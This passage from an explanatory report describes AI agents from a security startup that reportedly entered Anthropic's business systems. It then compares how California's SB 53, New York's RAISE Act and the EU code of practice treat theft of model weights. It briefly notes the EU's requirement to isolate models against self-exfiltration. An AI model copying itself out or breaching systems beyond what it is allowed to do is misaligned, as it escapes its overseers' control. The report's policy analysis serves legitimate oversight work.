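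The other case was a real intrusion. Researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said it exposed some customer contact and account details, but not weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking Anthropic's bug-bounty rules, which Cathedral denied.

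Cathedral had good reason to advertise its most impressive find, and it described salaries and messages, not weights. This intrusion therefore probably missed the weights, but Cathedral's account can't rule out that someone else had reached them by another route. OpenAI apparently took Cathedral's skills seriously, because it announced on 2 November that the startup's researchers would help test OpenAI's defences.

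### What developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "critical safety incident" to include "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" (California Legislature, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that such an incident counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same condition, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

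The European Union takes a broader approach in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
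|---|---|---|---|
| When a theft of weights counts | If it causes death or injury | If it causes death or injury | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 5 days |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Recall of copies | Not required | Not required | Not required |

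The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reports the California deadline, which shortens to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In New York, the 72 hours start once the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). BCLP, another law firm, reports the European deadline.

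The injury condition leaves a large gap. If a developer discovered that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model, and nobody had yet been hurt, the weights clauses in California and New York would not require a report, though other cybersecurity laws might. New York's original version, signed in December 2025, was stricter. It covered theft, unauthorised access and even "inadvertent release" of weights if the incident gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. Lawmakers replaced that wording in 2026 when they brought the act closer to California's.

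At least one developer has supported a broader rule. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a definition that includes any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights, with no mention of injury. Officials would at least learn from reports under that definition that a dangerous model might be in someone else's hands, while they still had time to prepare for its use.

To prevent leaks, California and New York also require large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* quotes this wording for California, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* quotes it for New York. Neither mentions a minimum security level. The EU code is more specific. Its signatories must state which attackers their defences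 are meant to stop and run background checks on people who could read or change the weights. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, they must also isolate models to reduce the risk that one copies itself out.

An incident report in New York must give the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. The list does not include a plan for recovering stolen copies. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to withdraw or recall a model. A company could comply by switching off its own service, but it could not do the same to a copy on a thief's servers.
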